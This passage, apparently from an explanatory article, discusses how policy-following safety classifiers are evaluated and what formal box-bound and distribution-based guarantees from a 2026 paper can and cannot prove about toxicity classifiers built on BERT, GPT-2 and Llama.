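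Such changes should be easier to make with text classifiers that read a policy, but the evidence is limited. Berlin and Swanda found that the smaller, 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard model was about as consistent with Opus 4.6 as much larger models were for most of the labels they tested. But for some combinations of category and definition, it failed to produce a readable verdict for up to 4.8% of conversations. Berlin and Swanda excluded these conversations from the comparison, but a company using the classifier would have to decide whether to block them.

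These results also don't show whether a classifier responds correctly when one clause of its policy changes. A company could test this with 200 texts and two versions of its scam policy, one that allows fake scam messages for staff training and one that forbids them. Suppose the change should affect only 50 of the texts, all clearly marked as staff exercises. A classifier that ignores the policy but has otherwise learned the category well would get the other 150 right under both versions and wouldn't change its verdict on any of the 50. One that overreacts to the stricter wording might change its verdict on all 50 and wrongly start to flag leaflets too. The company therefore needs to count the correct changes and the unwanted ones separately.

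### What formal guarantees prove

All these tests check a limited number of texts, whereas a mathematical proof could in principle cover infinitely many cases. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempt such a proof for the last step of a classifier.

By that step, the classifier has turned the text into a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$, called its representation. It multiplies each number by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A higher total always gives a higher score. Now take a "box" of representations in which each $x_i$ lies between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

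$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i).$$

If the lowest total gives a score above the threshold, the classifier flags every text whose representation is inside the box. For example, let the weights be 2 and −1, with $b = 0$. If $x_1$ ranges from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1, the lowest total is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 1$, which gives a score of about 0.73. The box passes at a threshold of 0.7 but fails at 0.8.

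Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and drew boxes around the representations of 10,000 texts labelled toxic. With either one large box or several small ones, they always found a point inside that the classifier wouldn't flag. They can't turn such a point back into text, so it might not correspond to anything a person could write.

They also found toxic texts in the data used to draw the boxes that scored as low as 0.002, so these classifiers have real failures. But running the classifiers on those texts is enough to reveal these failures. Because any box that contains a missed text must fail, the proof adds little in that case.

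A box that passed would be more informative, but the guarantee would still have large gaps. Harmful texts can have representations outside the box. For the Llama-based classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues held back. The boxes also depend entirely on the examples used to draw them, so a guarantee based on toxic texts wouldn't cover scams. The proof covers only the last step, not the much more complicated process that turns a text into a representation.

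The second method replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful representations, then calculates what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the thresholds that best separated toxic from harmless texts, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures estimate recall, and their accuracy depends on how well the distributions fit. The Llama-based classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in its ordinary test, so its 80% may partly reflect a poor fit.

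Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share from 55% to 100%. At the lower threshold, its published precision implies that it also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts in the ordinary test. The guarantee checks only for misses, not false positives, so a classifier that flagged every text would pass perfectly.
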